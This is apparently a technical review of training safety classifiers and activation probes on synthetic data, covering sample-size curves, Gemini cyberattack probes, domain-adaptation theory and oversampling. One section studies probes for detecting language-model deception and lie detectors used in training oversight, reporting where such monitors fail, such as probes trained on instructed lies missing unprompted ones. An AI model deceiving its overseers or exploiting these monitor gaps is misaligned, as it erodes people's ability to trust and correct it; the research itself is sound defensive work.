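A(n) = L + (U − L) / [1 + (n/m)^(−k)]

L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches and k sets its steepness. The half-gain size m is the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its total improvement.

| What the probe detects | Median half-gain size, all kinds mixed | Half-gain size for a single kind | AUC when trained on one kind and tested on the others |
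|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 22 | 7 | 0.98 |
| Harmful replies | 22 | 7 | 0.86 |
| Following instructions | 164 | 11 | 0.80 |

A "kind" here is a type of conversation that matches one of the test datasets, such as a medical dialogue or a reply that ignores a new document. In all three cases, the probe needs about the same small number of examples to learn any single kind. The cases differ in how much learning one kind helps the probe with the others. Training on high-stakes medical notes helps it a good deal with high-stakes chatbot conversations, but training on unjustified refusals helps it less with replies that contradict their source.

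Builders can estimate this before they see any real traffic. They list the K kinds they expect, generate examples of each, train a probe on one kind and measure its AUC, T, on the generated examples of the others. Checkervarty's rule of thumb is that the mixed set needs

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a single kind. For instruction-following, with K = 6 and T = 0.80, the formula gives 3, while the measured multiple was about 5. On generated data, the estimate was within a factor of two for eight of 13 test datasets. It also depends on the builder's list of kinds, so it says nothing about a danger that nobody thought to include.

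The curves also show whether a probe has too few training examples or the wrong ones. When Checkervarty trained on real examples of the right kind, every probe reached an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. With generated examples of the same kind, AUC levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96, and adding more examples did not close the gap. Better generation prompts, written by a language model that had seen samples from a test dataset, raised the final AUC by up to 0.23 but hardly changed the half-gain size.

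In one case, more data made the probe worse. Llama-3.3-70B wrote instruction-following examples from a general prompt that contained only a definition and one example. The probe's AUC rose to 0.78 with 80 of these examples and then fell to 0.71 with 590. The drop is consistent with a larger sample bringing the probe closer to a wrong rule, but the AUC rose between those two sizes for the other three generators.

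### Long prompts and long conversations

Google DeepMind faced a different kind of mismatch when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Unlike most builders, the team had real traffic and short attack requests curated by security experts. It still needed synthetic data for very long prompts and for conversations in which the harmful purpose emerges only over several turns. The team made the long prompts by combining short requests with large amounts of code. It trained the probes on the multi-turn conversations but not on the long prompts, because training on long prompts takes a lot of compute.

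Each probe's threshold was chosen to minimise a weighted sum of error rates on validation data, with a weight of 50 on the false alarm rate for ordinary prompts and 5 on the miss rate. The weights reflect how common attacks are as well as how bad each kind of error is. If one real prompt in 10,000 were an attack, these weights would amount to treating a miss as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, despite the smaller weight on misses.

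| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | False alarms on long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
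| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful passage in a long prompt hardly affects the result. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most, but its score is still an average. The probe Kramár and colleagues selected computes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. This reduced misses on long prompts from 87.9% to 3.0% without any long prompts in training. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

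The builders could solve this problem through architecture because they knew the real data would be longer but the harmful part would look much the same. Multi-turn conversations are harder. The selected probe missed more than a quarter of the harmful ones in the test, even though its training data included synthetic examples. Part of the reason may be that the team made the benign examples by joining single-turn conversations, which may not resemble the way real conversations develop. But the task itself is also difficult, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did not learn from these examples, missed 13.5%.

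No classifier did best on every kind of data. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable architecture and varied training data. Their results informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. They also found that a system using a probe for clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for about 8% of prompts could have a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone.

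### Behaviour on instruction and behaviour that arises unprompted

Unlike the probes described so far, which detect something about the text, a deception probe has to detect something about the model producing it, so the method of generating examples matters more. The easiest way to get deceptive answers is to tell a model to deceive, but its activations may then reflect the instruction and the model's compliance, both of which are absent when a model deceives unprompted.

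Text that the model under study did not write raises a similar problem. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's internal state may differ when it chooses to lie and when it processes a lie somebody else wrote. They therefore tried having the model under study generate both truthful and deceptive answers, which another model checked. About 90% of the prompts yielded a usable pair. These answers were closer to the model's own style but still not fully natural, because the team had to prompt for the deception.

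Checkervarty, Kirch and colleagues (2026) found in *The impact of off-policy training data on probe generalisation* that the effect of the generation method "varies greatly by behaviour". It was largest for behaviours defined by the intent of a response rather than its surface form. A probe for deception therefore seems more at risk than one for, say, the language or format of an answer. The team also concluded that closing the gap between domains may take much more varied training data.

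Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each scenario gave the model a fact and then a question about it. The instructed version included an order to answer honestly, make something up or leave something out, while the spontaneous version included only an incentive to deceive. Luikham trained linear probes on each version and tested them on both. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive answers.

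| Trained on | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 100% | 89.3% |
| Spontaneous deception | 98.0% | 93.4% |

A builder who tested only on instructed deception would see a perfect score. The loss on spontaneous deception is moderate, but the 89.3% score there was the best among several ways of choosing which tokens the probe reads. When the probes also had to classify the type of deception, those trained on instructed answers largely failed on spontaneous ones. One such probe identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, compared with 93% and 77% for a probe trained on spontaneous answers. The probe trained on instructed answers still labelled almost every honest answer correctly.

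Luikham also compared the directions in activation space that separate honest from deceptive answers. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The cosine between the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. The two kinds of deception therefore share only part of their internal representation.

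Instructed and spontaneous deception also differ in timing. At the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins, a probe trained on spontaneous deception was right only 53% of the time, little better than guessing. In the instructed version, the prompt already contains the instruction to deceive, so a probe can learn to recognise that instruction. Even so, the probe trained on instructed deception that transferred best to spontaneous deception was trained on that same token, so it must have learned something common to both.

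Examples of spontaneous deception seem to be better training data for a probe than examples of instructed deception. Probes trained on spontaneous examples came within 2 points of the best result on instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed examples fell about 4 points short of the best result on spontaneous deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves fainter traces, so a probe trained on it may have to learn something more general. However, the study covers only one model, and another language model wrote the scenarios, which nobody has confirmed are realistic.

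Hollinsworth and colleagues examined how such a mismatch affects a lie detector in use. In their method, the detector sends suspicious answers to careful, expensive review and the rest to a cheap check, and the resulting judgements then train the model. When the detector's training data matched the task and its threshold caught 99% of lies, the share of answers with undetected deception fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. When the detector had trained on a different dataset, the false alarm rate could rise to impractical levels, where the expensive reviewers would also have to read a large share of the honest answers.

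Collecting spontaneous examples of deception brings back the problem of labels. When a model is instructed to deceive, the builder knows what it was supposed to do, though not always whether it did it. Without that instruction, someone has to judge each answer. Luikham used GPT-4.1 Mini as the judge, and in a check of 120 answers it agreed with a human on 85% of judgements about fabrication and 82% of those about omission. Some of the disagreements were systematic. The judge sometimes counted an answer as deceptive for leaving out details the user had not needed, and a probe trained on enough of its labels would learn to do the same.

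## Repairing the gap with unlabelled real data

A company that runs a chatbot or a baggage scanner usually has plenty of real inputs and lacks only the labels. In domain adaptation, the builder trains a classifier on labelled data from one distribution, here the stand-in, and uses unlabelled data from a second, here the real inputs, to try to make the classifier work there too. If this were reliable, a builder could start with a rough stand-in and use everyday traffic to correct for its flaws.

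### How large the gap is in images

The gap is easiest to measure in images, because researchers often have labelled real ones to test on. Bhowmik, Wang and Gaus (2019), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, studied X-ray scans of baggage. They rotated images of 123 isolated firearms, firearm parts and knives and superimposed them on 3,366 scans of harmless bags. They made about 7,600 composites, as many as they had real scans of prohibited items. The two kinds are hard to tell apart by eye. The researchers trained the same detector on real scans, on composites, and on a half-and-half mixture of the same total size. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a detector finds the items with few false alarms.

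| Training images | Firearms | Firearm parts | Knives | Mean, real scans | Mean, composites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real scans | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Composites | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Half and half | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The first three columns of scores are for real scans. On composites, the first two detectors both scored 0.91, so someone with only composites to test on would have concluded that compositing did not hurt performance. On real scans, it lowered scores by 0.10 on average and by 0.19 for knives. Bhowmik and colleagues attribute the loss partly to the small number of distinct items, so more realistic compositing alone would probably not remove it. The more recent X-ray system in *Taming Generative Synthetic Data for X-ray Prohibited Item Detection* (2025) still trains on generated and real scans together, to keep flaws in the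 generated ones from hurting performance on real bags.

The usual task in driving research is to assign every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. Labelling one photograph by hand takes about an hour and a half, or up to 3.3 hours if it shows bad weather (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing*). A video game can label its own frames automatically. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, trained a large pretrained vision model on frames from the game GTA5 and tested it on Cityscapes, a set of real street photographs. It scored 71.8, compared with about 85 for a model trained on labelled Cityscapes photographs. The score is mean intersection over union. For each class, it divides the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to that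 class by the number that either the model or the true labels assign to it, then averages over 19 classes.

The size of the gap depends on the real data as well as the stand-in. *RealDriveSim* (2025) compared several synthetic driving datasets without any adaptation. The best one for Cityscapes was Synscapes, which was designed to match it. The best one for BDD, a set of American street scenes, was GTA5, which imitates American streets.

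### What unlabelled data can guarantee

The standard theory of domain adaptation starts from a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, call it the foundation of many later methods. As before, let R(h) be the error of a classifier h on real data and S(h) its error on synthetic data. Among all the classifiers that the builder's model can represent, let h* be the one with the lowest combined error, and call that combined error λ:

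λ = S(h*) + R(h*)

The last ingredient is a measure of how different the inputs are. Take any two classifiers that the model can represent, and compare how often they disagree on real inputs with how often they disagree on synthetic ones. D is the largest such difference. Apart from a term for the limited size of the samples, the bound is

R(h) ≤ S(h) + D + λ

The bound follows from adding three inequalities. The real error of h is at most R(h*) plus the share of real inputs on which h and h* disagree. That share is at most D larger than the share of synthetic inputs on which they disagree. Wherever two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, so the share of synthetic inputs on which h and h* disagree is at most S(h) + S(h*).

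The blatant stand-in replaces N(3,1) with N(4,1). With equal base rates and a model that can only set a threshold, the synthetic error is 2.3%, D is 19.1 percentage points and λ is 9.8 percentage points. These add up to a bound of 31% on the real-data error, which is actually 9.1%.

A builder can estimate D without labels, because it depends only on how often classifiers disagree with one another. But λ contains R(h*), an error on real data, and measuring that error requires real labels. Most adaptation methods therefore reduce the first two terms and assume the third, λ, is small.

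A better algorithm cannot remove the need for such assumptions, as Ben-David, Lu, Luu and Pál proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010). They examined three assumptions: that real and synthetic data have the same label probability η, that their inputs are similar (a small D), and that some available classifier does well on both (a small λ). If either the second or the third is dropped, the other two are not enough to guarantee success for any algorithm that has no real labels.

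Suppose all the synthetic requests are in English and all the real ones are in another language, so D is large. The real labels could follow either of two opposite patterns, and for each pattern, some classifier may label every input in both languages correctly. The algorithm receives the same data either way, so in one of the two cases its classifier is wrong on at least half of the real inputs.

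The other example is the odd and even multiples of 0.001. D is tiny for simple thresholds because no threshold can separate the two sets. If all the synthetic values are dangerous, the real ones could be all dangerous or all benign. Both cases are consistent with a shared η because no value occurs in both sets.

### Perfect alignment with every answer wrong

Many methods try to reduce D by changing the features. They train a network to produce features that have the same distribution for synthetic and real inputs, and train a classifier on the labelled synthetic features. Zhao's team constructed an example in which the two distributions match exactly and the classifier makes no errors on synthetic inputs, yet it misclassifies every real input.

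1. Synthetic inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 are dangerous. Real inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 are dangerous. A rule that flags everything between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no errors on either.
2. The feature network adds 1 to each synthetic input and subtracts 1 from each real one. Both sets of features are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every measure of distance between them is zero.
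3. Among these features, the synthetic examples are dangerous above 1/2 and the real ones are dangerous below it.
4. The classifier learns from the synthetic labels to flag features above 1/2. It has no synthetic errors and is wrong on every real input.

A different classifier would not help, because each feature value has opposite labels in the synthetic and real sets. Any prediction is wrong for exactly one of them, so a classifier's error rates on the two sets always add up to 100%.

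The bound still holds, but it is no longer useful. For classifiers that flag an interval, the change of features lowers D from 1 to 0 but raises λ from 0 to 1. The alignment has moved the whole problem from D, which a builder can measure, to λ, which a builder can't.

Another feature network could have added 1 to each synthetic input as before, but replaced each real input x with 2 − x. That would align the two sets just as perfectly, and every real answer would be right. No one can tell from the unlabelled data which of the two networks training has produced.

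*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. It gives a small example in which the training objective of many alignment methods is at its minimum while the error on real data is arbitrarily bad. In other examples, where the real and synthetic inputs partly overlap, training on the labelled data alone does better than aligning. In recent work on driving scenes, Fan and colleagues likewise note that matching the overall distribution of features does not guarantee that the classes remain separable, so they add terms to the training objective that pull each class together and push different classes apart.

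### When the classes occur in different proportions

In the example above, half of the inputs were dangerous in both sets. If the proportions differ, perfect alignment causes errors even without an unlucky choice of features. Suppose half of the synthetic examples but only 1% of real inputs are dangerous. Once the features have the same distribution in both sets, any classifier that uses them flags the same share of each. A classifier that makes no errors on the synthetic examples flags half of them, so it also flags half of the real inputs, and at least 49% of real inputs are false alarms.

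Zhao and colleagues prove a general version that also covers imperfect alignment. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that runs from 0 to 1. Let J_label be the divergence between the class proportions in the two datasets and J_feature the divergence between their features. If J_label is at least as large as J_feature, then

S(h) + R(h) ≥ ½ (√J_label − √J_feature)²

With perfect alignment and the proportions above, the bound gives a combined error of at least 14%. Counting flags gives a stronger result in this case, and Zhao's team acknowledge that their bound is not the tightest possible. The bound implies that if the class proportions differ and the synthetic error is already low, better alignment eventually increases the real error.

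This is normally the case for safety filters, since builders often balance the synthetic classes and real danger is rare. If the dangerous behaviour has never occurred, unlabelled traffic contains no examples of it. Perfect alignment would then make the synthetic dangerous examples indistinguishable from ordinary traffic, when the filter needs to tell them apart.

A builder who knows the base rate can remove this conflict by giving the synthetic data the same class proportions, but alignment then does very little for the dangerous class. At a base rate of one in ten thousand, the real and synthetic feature distributions can be within 0.0001 of each other in total variation even if the real and synthetic dangerous classes do not overlap at all.

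Experiments on photographs of digits followed the pattern the theory predicts. Zhao's team adapted networks between three datasets with different proportions of each digit. In all four tests, accuracy on the unlabelled dataset rose within the first ten iterations, then gradually fell, even as accuracy on the labelled dataset continued to improve. Stopping at the peak would have kept the benefit, but the researchers could see the peak only because they had labels for the unlabelled dataset that the networks were not given, and without such labels there is no direct way to know when to stop.

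### Adversarial alignment in OpenAI's moderation system

The usual way to align features is adversarial training. One network produces the features, a second classifies them, and a third, the discriminator, predicts from the features which dataset an input came from. The first network is trained to raise the classifier's accuracy and lower the discriminator's.

Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, used a version of this at OpenAI to build a filter for sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content. Their third network, a critic, gives each text a score. Training minimises

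classification loss + 0.01 × the largest gap the critic can find

where the gap is the difference between the average scores of the labelled texts and of production traffic. The team limited the size of the critic's weights, so that it could not enlarge the gap simply by scaling up its scores. They found this more stable than an ordinary discriminator.

They tested it at three stages of a typical project. In the first, the training data was about 90,000 labelled public texts from academic datasets and the web. The second added 69,000 curated synthetic examples, and the third added 60,000 labelled texts from production. At each stage they trained one model without alignment and one with it, and the aligned model also received 100,000 unlabelled production texts. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve on production traffic, which is roughly the share of flags that are correct,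 averaged over all levels of sensitivity. Each cell gives the result without alignment, then with it.

| Category | Public data | Plus synthetic | Plus labelled production data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.063 → 0.281 | 0.086 → 0.296 | 0.621 → 0.632 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 → 0.453 | 0.093 → 0.507 | 0.443 → 0.533 |
| Hate with threats of violence | 0.393 → 0.643 | 0.570 → 0.577 | 0.851 → 0.854 |
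| Hate | 0.417 → 0.491 | 0.551 → 0.476 | 0.843 → 0.818 |

When Markov and colleagues trained on public data alone, alignment improved performance in all eight categories they measured, and by a great deal in the rare ones. After they added synthetic examples, it improved five categories and worsened three, some only slightly. After they added labelled production data, it again improved five and worsened three, and most of the gains were small. They suspect that, for hate, the network could not find features that worked well for both public and production text.

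For graphic violence, adding synthetic examples lowered the ordinary model's score from 0.165 to 0.093 but raised the aligned model's from 0.453 to 0.507. Alignment may have kept the model from relying on peculiarities of the synthetic text, but this is tentative because each score is an average of only three training runs. A similar repair barely helped Fomin's classifiers for malicious prompts.

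These gains came despite very low base rates. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, so at that rate 100,000 production texts would have contained about 40 examples. The gains do not contradict Zhao's lower bound, which becomes severe only when alignment is close to perfect, because the weight of 0.01 probably kept alignment loose. The measure also depends only on how well the model ranks texts, so a model that flags far too many texts can still score well if it ranks the worst ones first.

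The experiment shows how much labels help. For self-harm, 100,000 unlabelled production texts raised the score to about 0.3, while 60,000 labelled ones raised it to more than 0.6. The experiment does not isolate the gap between synthetic and real text, because most of the labelled data in the first two stages was real text from other sources.

The team also used unlabelled traffic to decide what to label. They repeatedly ran the current model over 500,000 production texts and selected about 2,000 for labelling, favouring those it rated as likely to be harmful and those with uncertain predictions. Self-harm made up 1.85% of texts selected this way, compared with 0.09% of a random selection.

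### Correcting the base rate

A more modest repair leaves the features alone and corrects only the class proportions. It assumes label shift, meaning that p1 and p0 are the same in both datasets and only the base rate differs. The builder first measures, on held-out labelled data, the share a of dangerous examples and the share b of benign ones that the classifier flags. If it flags a share f of real traffic, then f = πa + (1 − π)b, and so

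π = (f − b) / (a − b)

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the version for many classes. A table of how often the classifier confuses each class with every other class replaces the shares. Inverting this table directly is numerically unstable, so the builder solves a small optimisation problem instead. The method needs no labels for the real data.

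This can work well even with a flawed stand-in. For example, the blatant stand-in puts the boundary at 2 when the classes are balanced, and the classifier flags 97.7% of the synthetic dangerous examples and 2.3% of the benign ones. If 1% of real traffic is dangerous, it flags 3.1% of that traffic, and the formula gives a base rate of 0.86%, close to the true 1%. Using this estimate moves the boundary to 3.19 and reduces the error on real data from 2.4% to 0.65%. The best possible boundary is 3.03, with an error of 0.63%.

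The estimate becomes less reliable as the dangerous class gets rarer. If the true base rate is 0.01%, dangerous inputs raise the share of flagged traffic by less than 0.01 percentage points, and a builder would need about 3.3 million real inputs for that increase to equal even one standard error of the measurement. A small error in the assumed false positive rate can also outweigh that increase. If 2.5% of real benign inputs set off the classifier instead of 2.3%, the formula gives a base rate of about 0.24% even when no inputs are dangerous. A builder whose benign training data is recent real traffic can mostly avoid this second problem.

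For images, the assumption that p1 and p0 are the same in both datasets usually fails. Tachet des Combes and colleagues point out that synthetic and real images of the same class do not overlap at all, and therefore assume that only the features of each class match. Their algorithms estimate the class proportions, use them to reweight the labelled examples, and align the reweighted features with the real ones. This improved three standard alignment methods, especially when the proportions differed greatly between the datasets.

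Reweighting avoids the false alarms that mismatched proportions cause, but it doesn't repair Zhao's counterexample. The features there are already aligned, and the classes have equal proportions in both datasets, so every weight is 1. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that their approach works if the features form separate groups and each group contains the same class in both datasets, but checking this too requires real labels. They also bound how far the real and synthetic features of a class can differ, using a formula that divides by the share of the rarest class. If there is no synthetic error, the reweighted features align perfectly, the real error is 1% and a dangerous class makes up 1% of traffic, the formula gives a bound of 1 on total variation, which holds for any two distributions.

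### Adapting a model without its training data

Sometimes the builder has a trained model but not the data behind it. An agency that lawfully holds illegal images, for instance, might share a classifier but not the images. Source-free adaptation adjusts such a model using only unlabelled real inputs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Source-free Domain Adaptation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes one family of methods that replaces the missing data, either with a generative network or by sampling features, rather than inputs, from Gaussians.

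Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Source-Free Domain Adaptation via Distribution Estimation*, do this as follows.

1. Take the weights that the model's last layer uses for each class as a first guess at the centre of that class.
2. Sort the real inputs' features into clusters, starting from those centres, and label each input by its cluster. Discard inputs that are too far from any centre.
3. Give each class a Gaussian. The direction of its mean comes from the model's weights, its length from the average real feature, and the covariance from the real features in the cluster.
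4. Sample artificial features from the Gaussians and train the network to bring real features closer to those of the same class and further from the others.
5. Repeat from the second step, leaving the last layer unchanged.

Matching only means and covariances has the limits discussed earlier, but the clustering can do more damage because it creates the labels. In the running example, suppose clustering starts from centres at 0 and 4, as learned from the blatant stand-in, while real dangerous inputs follow N(3,1). Each round assigns every real input to the nearer centre, then moves each centre to the average of the inputs assigned to it. The boundary is midway between the centres.

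| Round | Boundary if half of real inputs are dangerous | Boundary if 1% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 1.59 | 0.84 |
| Limit | 1.50 | 0.06 |

When the two classes are equal in size, unlabelled data repairs the stand-in completely. At a base rate of 1%, the same procedure splits the benign class in two and flags nearly half of it, because the two largest groups in the data are no longer the dangerous and benign classes.

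Other methods explicitly assume balanced classes. *VDM-DA* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives every class the same weight and a round Gaussian of the same width, which depends on the distance between the two closest class centres. In *Source-free Domain Adaptation via Distributional Alignment by Matching Batch Normalization Statistics*, Ishii and Sugiyama (2021) match feature means and variances to those that many networks store during training. They acknowledge that this matching does not guarantee a working classifier, so they also train the network to make confident predictions for each input and varied predictions across inputs. The predictions of a two-class filter vary most when it flags half of all traffic.

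These methods can be very effective on a balanced problem. VisDA is a benchmark for transfer from synthetic to real images, with more than 200,000 images in 12 classes. *Reconciling a Centroid-Hypothesis Conflict in Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (Diamant, Jennings and colleagues, 2022) lists VisDA results for one type of network. Its average per-class accuracy on real images was 46.6% without adaptation and 84% to 88% with various source-free methods, including 86.5% with the method of Ding and colleagues. Accuracy on knives rose from 6.3% to more than 95%.

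Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on one class falls. In the same comparison, a second round of training raised the average accuracy of a method called SHOT from 85.5% to 87.3%, but lowered its accuracy on trucks from 49.1% to 28.8%. A model that trains on its own answers can reinforce its mistakes, and Diamant and colleagues call this accumulation of errors one of the main challenges in the field. They also cite earlier work on cases where the labelled classes were balanced but some real classes were rare. Methods that match distributions generalised poorly in those cases, while training on a model's own labels was more robust.

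### When adaptation beats ordinary training

For several years, broad comparisons were discouraging. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets that tests a harder problem, in which the builder has labelled data from several sources but nothing from the one where the classifier will work. Ordinary training, carefully tuned, did about as well as the specialised methods. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added unlabelled data to eight datasets with realistic shifts, and alignment and self-training had only limited success on them.

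Englert and colleagues report more favourable results for driving scenes, measured on Cityscapes, but the benefit depends heavily on the labelled data. In their method, a slowly changing copy of the network labels the real photographs, and the network trains on those labels, weighted by the copy's confidence.

| Labelled training data | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| GTA5 (synthetic) | 71.8 | 79.8 |
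| GTA5, SYNTHIA and Synscapes (synthetic) | 75.9 | 80.8 |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA and UrbanSyn (synthetic) | 79.7 | 81.5 |
| BDD (real) | 77.7 | 80.3 |
| BDD and two other real datasets | 83.0 | 82.7 |

With one synthetic dataset, adaptation closed more than half of the gap to a model trained on real labels. A simpler version that labelled the photographs once and never updated the labels reached only 73.6. The gain from adaptation shrank to 1.8 points with three synthetic datasets and disappeared with three real ones. Adding two more synthetic datasets improved the unadapted model about as much as adaptation had.

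A better reason to adapt may be that it makes the choice of synthetic dataset matter less. In the second and third rows, swapping one synthetic dataset for another changed the unadapted score by 3.8 points but the adapted score by only 0.7. This helps a builder who cannot test on real data and so does not know which synthetic dataset is better. Englert and colleagues accordingly see adaptation as a safeguard for cases where the labelled data may not be diverse enough, not as a standard part of training. Adaptation also did not make the model too specialised. On WildDash2, a set of difficult street scenes that the training never used, adaptation from GTA5 raised the score from 65.5 to 69.0.

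Adding more unlabelled photographs did not help much. With GTA5 as the labelled data, adding further Cityscapes photographs changed the score from 79.8 to 79.5, and adding photographs from four other real datasets changed it to 80.3. Englert and colleagues note that UDA-Bench, a 2024 comparison, also found limited gains from more unlabelled data. One would expect this if the remaining error comes mostly from λ, which cannot be estimated from unlabelled data.

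Progress since then has been incremental. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Cheon, Balasubramanian and Rameau, 2026) improved on strong existing methods by 1.3 and 1.4 points for two synthetic driving datasets. It identifies two weaknesses of earlier methods that would matter even more for a safety filter. Those methods learn only from pixels the model already labels with confidence, and they represent each class by an average that is unreliable for rare classes, which seldom appear during adaptation. The paper's method uses a model that outlines objects to extend confident labels to the surrounding pixels, and computes the averages with a separate, unchanging vision model.

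Even the rarer classes in driving benchmarks appear in the unlabelled photographs, whereas a filter's traffic may contain almost no dangerous inputs, or none. The driving results are therefore an optimistic guide to what adaptation can do for a filter. A small number of labels also improved the driving score more than adaptation did. Starting from the three synthetic datasets in the third row, Englert and colleagues added labels for 186 Cityscapes photographs, a sixteenth of the training set. This raised the score from 79.7 to 83.0 without adaptation, and from 81.5 to 85.1 with it, which matches the score with all the labels.

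## Combining a few real examples with many synthetic ones

A safety team may have a few real dangerous examples, perhaps twenty attacks from an incident report. Twenty are too few to train most classifiers, so the team has to either make new examples from them or add them to a stand-in dataset.

### Interpolating between real cases

The best-known way to add examples to a small class is SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, from 2002. *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet, 2024) describes it as follows.

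1. Pick one of the n real examples of the rare class at random and call it X_c.
2. Find its K nearest neighbours among the other real examples of that class. K is usually 5.
3. Pick one of these neighbours, X_k, at random.
4. Draw w uniformly between 0 and 1 and output Z = X_c + w(X_k − X_c).
5. Repeat until the rare class is large enough, often as large as the common one.

SMOTE interpolates between real examples of the rare class, so its outputs always fall inside their convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. The outputs don't necessarily fill the hull. If the real examples sit near the corners of a triangle, the outputs fall near its edges and the middle stays empty. Twenty examples span at most 19 dimensions, so with 1,000 features the outputs don't vary in the other 981 directions.

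Interpolation can also place synthetic dangerous examples among benign ones. In the earlier example, 98% of dangerous requests follow N(3,1) and 2% are coded requests around −5. Twenty real examples have a 67% chance of including no coded request, and SMOTE then never generates one. If they include exactly one, its five nearest neighbours all belong to the main group. About one in twenty synthetic examples then falls between −5 and that group, and more than half of these land within two units of zero, where 95% of benign requests are.

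Sakho and colleagues prove that, with K fixed, SMOTE's outputs approach the real distribution as n grows, but they do so by becoming near copies of real examples. The typical distance between an output and its X_c shrinks in proportion to (K/n)^(1/d), where d is the number of features. The outputs also thin out near the edge of the class. For a class that fills a ball of radius R fairly evenly, the density of outputs within ε of the surface is at most a constant times

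(n − 1)/K × (ε/R)^(1/4)

which falls to zero at the surface, while the real density does not. The theorem establishes that the thinning happens, but not that it matters much. For a uniform class in a three-dimensional ball of radius 1, with K = 5, the bound is 0.89 n ε^(1/4). With twenty examples, this drops below the true density only within about 0.00000003 of the surface.

A larger K makes the outputs more varied but widens the thinned region. When K is so large that any real example can serve as the neighbour, the outputs have only about two thirds of the variance of the real class. Part of the thinned edge faces the benign class, so the boundary shifts towards the dangerous side, as it did for generators that lost variety.

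### Oversampling compared with moving the threshold

Sakho and colleagues got the best results from random forests on 11 of 13 tabular datasets by leaving the class proportions alone. They then discarded rare cases to make the imbalance more severe. Rebalancing clearly helped on only six datasets, most of them severely imbalanced. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve for three of the six and the average over all six.

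| Dataset and share of rare cases | No rebalancing | Extra weight on rare cases | SMOTE | Gaussian variant of SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CreditCard, 0.2% | 0.776 | 0.783 | 0.773 | 0.747 |
| Phoneme, 1% | 0.198 | 0.211 | 0.224 | 0.269 |
| California, 1% | 0.298 | 0.283 | 0.242 | 0.322 |
| Average of six | 0.388 | 0.393 | 0.391 | 0.409 |

The team's own Gaussian variant of SMOTE fits a small Gaussian to a real example and its neighbours and samples from it, so its outputs can fall outside the hull. It did best or tied for best on four of the six. Ordinary SMOTE was on average no better than giving the rare cases more weight. Both versions of SMOTE helped on Phoneme, which had only about 40 rare cases at this setting and is therefore the closest of the three to a safety team's position.

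In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) compared resampling with moving the classification threshold. They used logistic regression to predict which ovarian tumours were malignant from the patient's age and two features of the tumour. The training data covered 2,695 patients, 518 of whom had a malignant tumour. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 whether they left the data alone, duplicated malignant cases, discarded benign ones or used SMOTE.

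At a threshold of 0.5, the model trained on the original data correctly identified 31% of malignant tumours and 96% of benign ones. Resampling raised the first figure to around 70% and lowered the second to about 75%. Lowering the original model's threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant cases in the training data, had a similar effect. In simulations where only 1% of cases were positive, resampling again did not raise the typical AUC.

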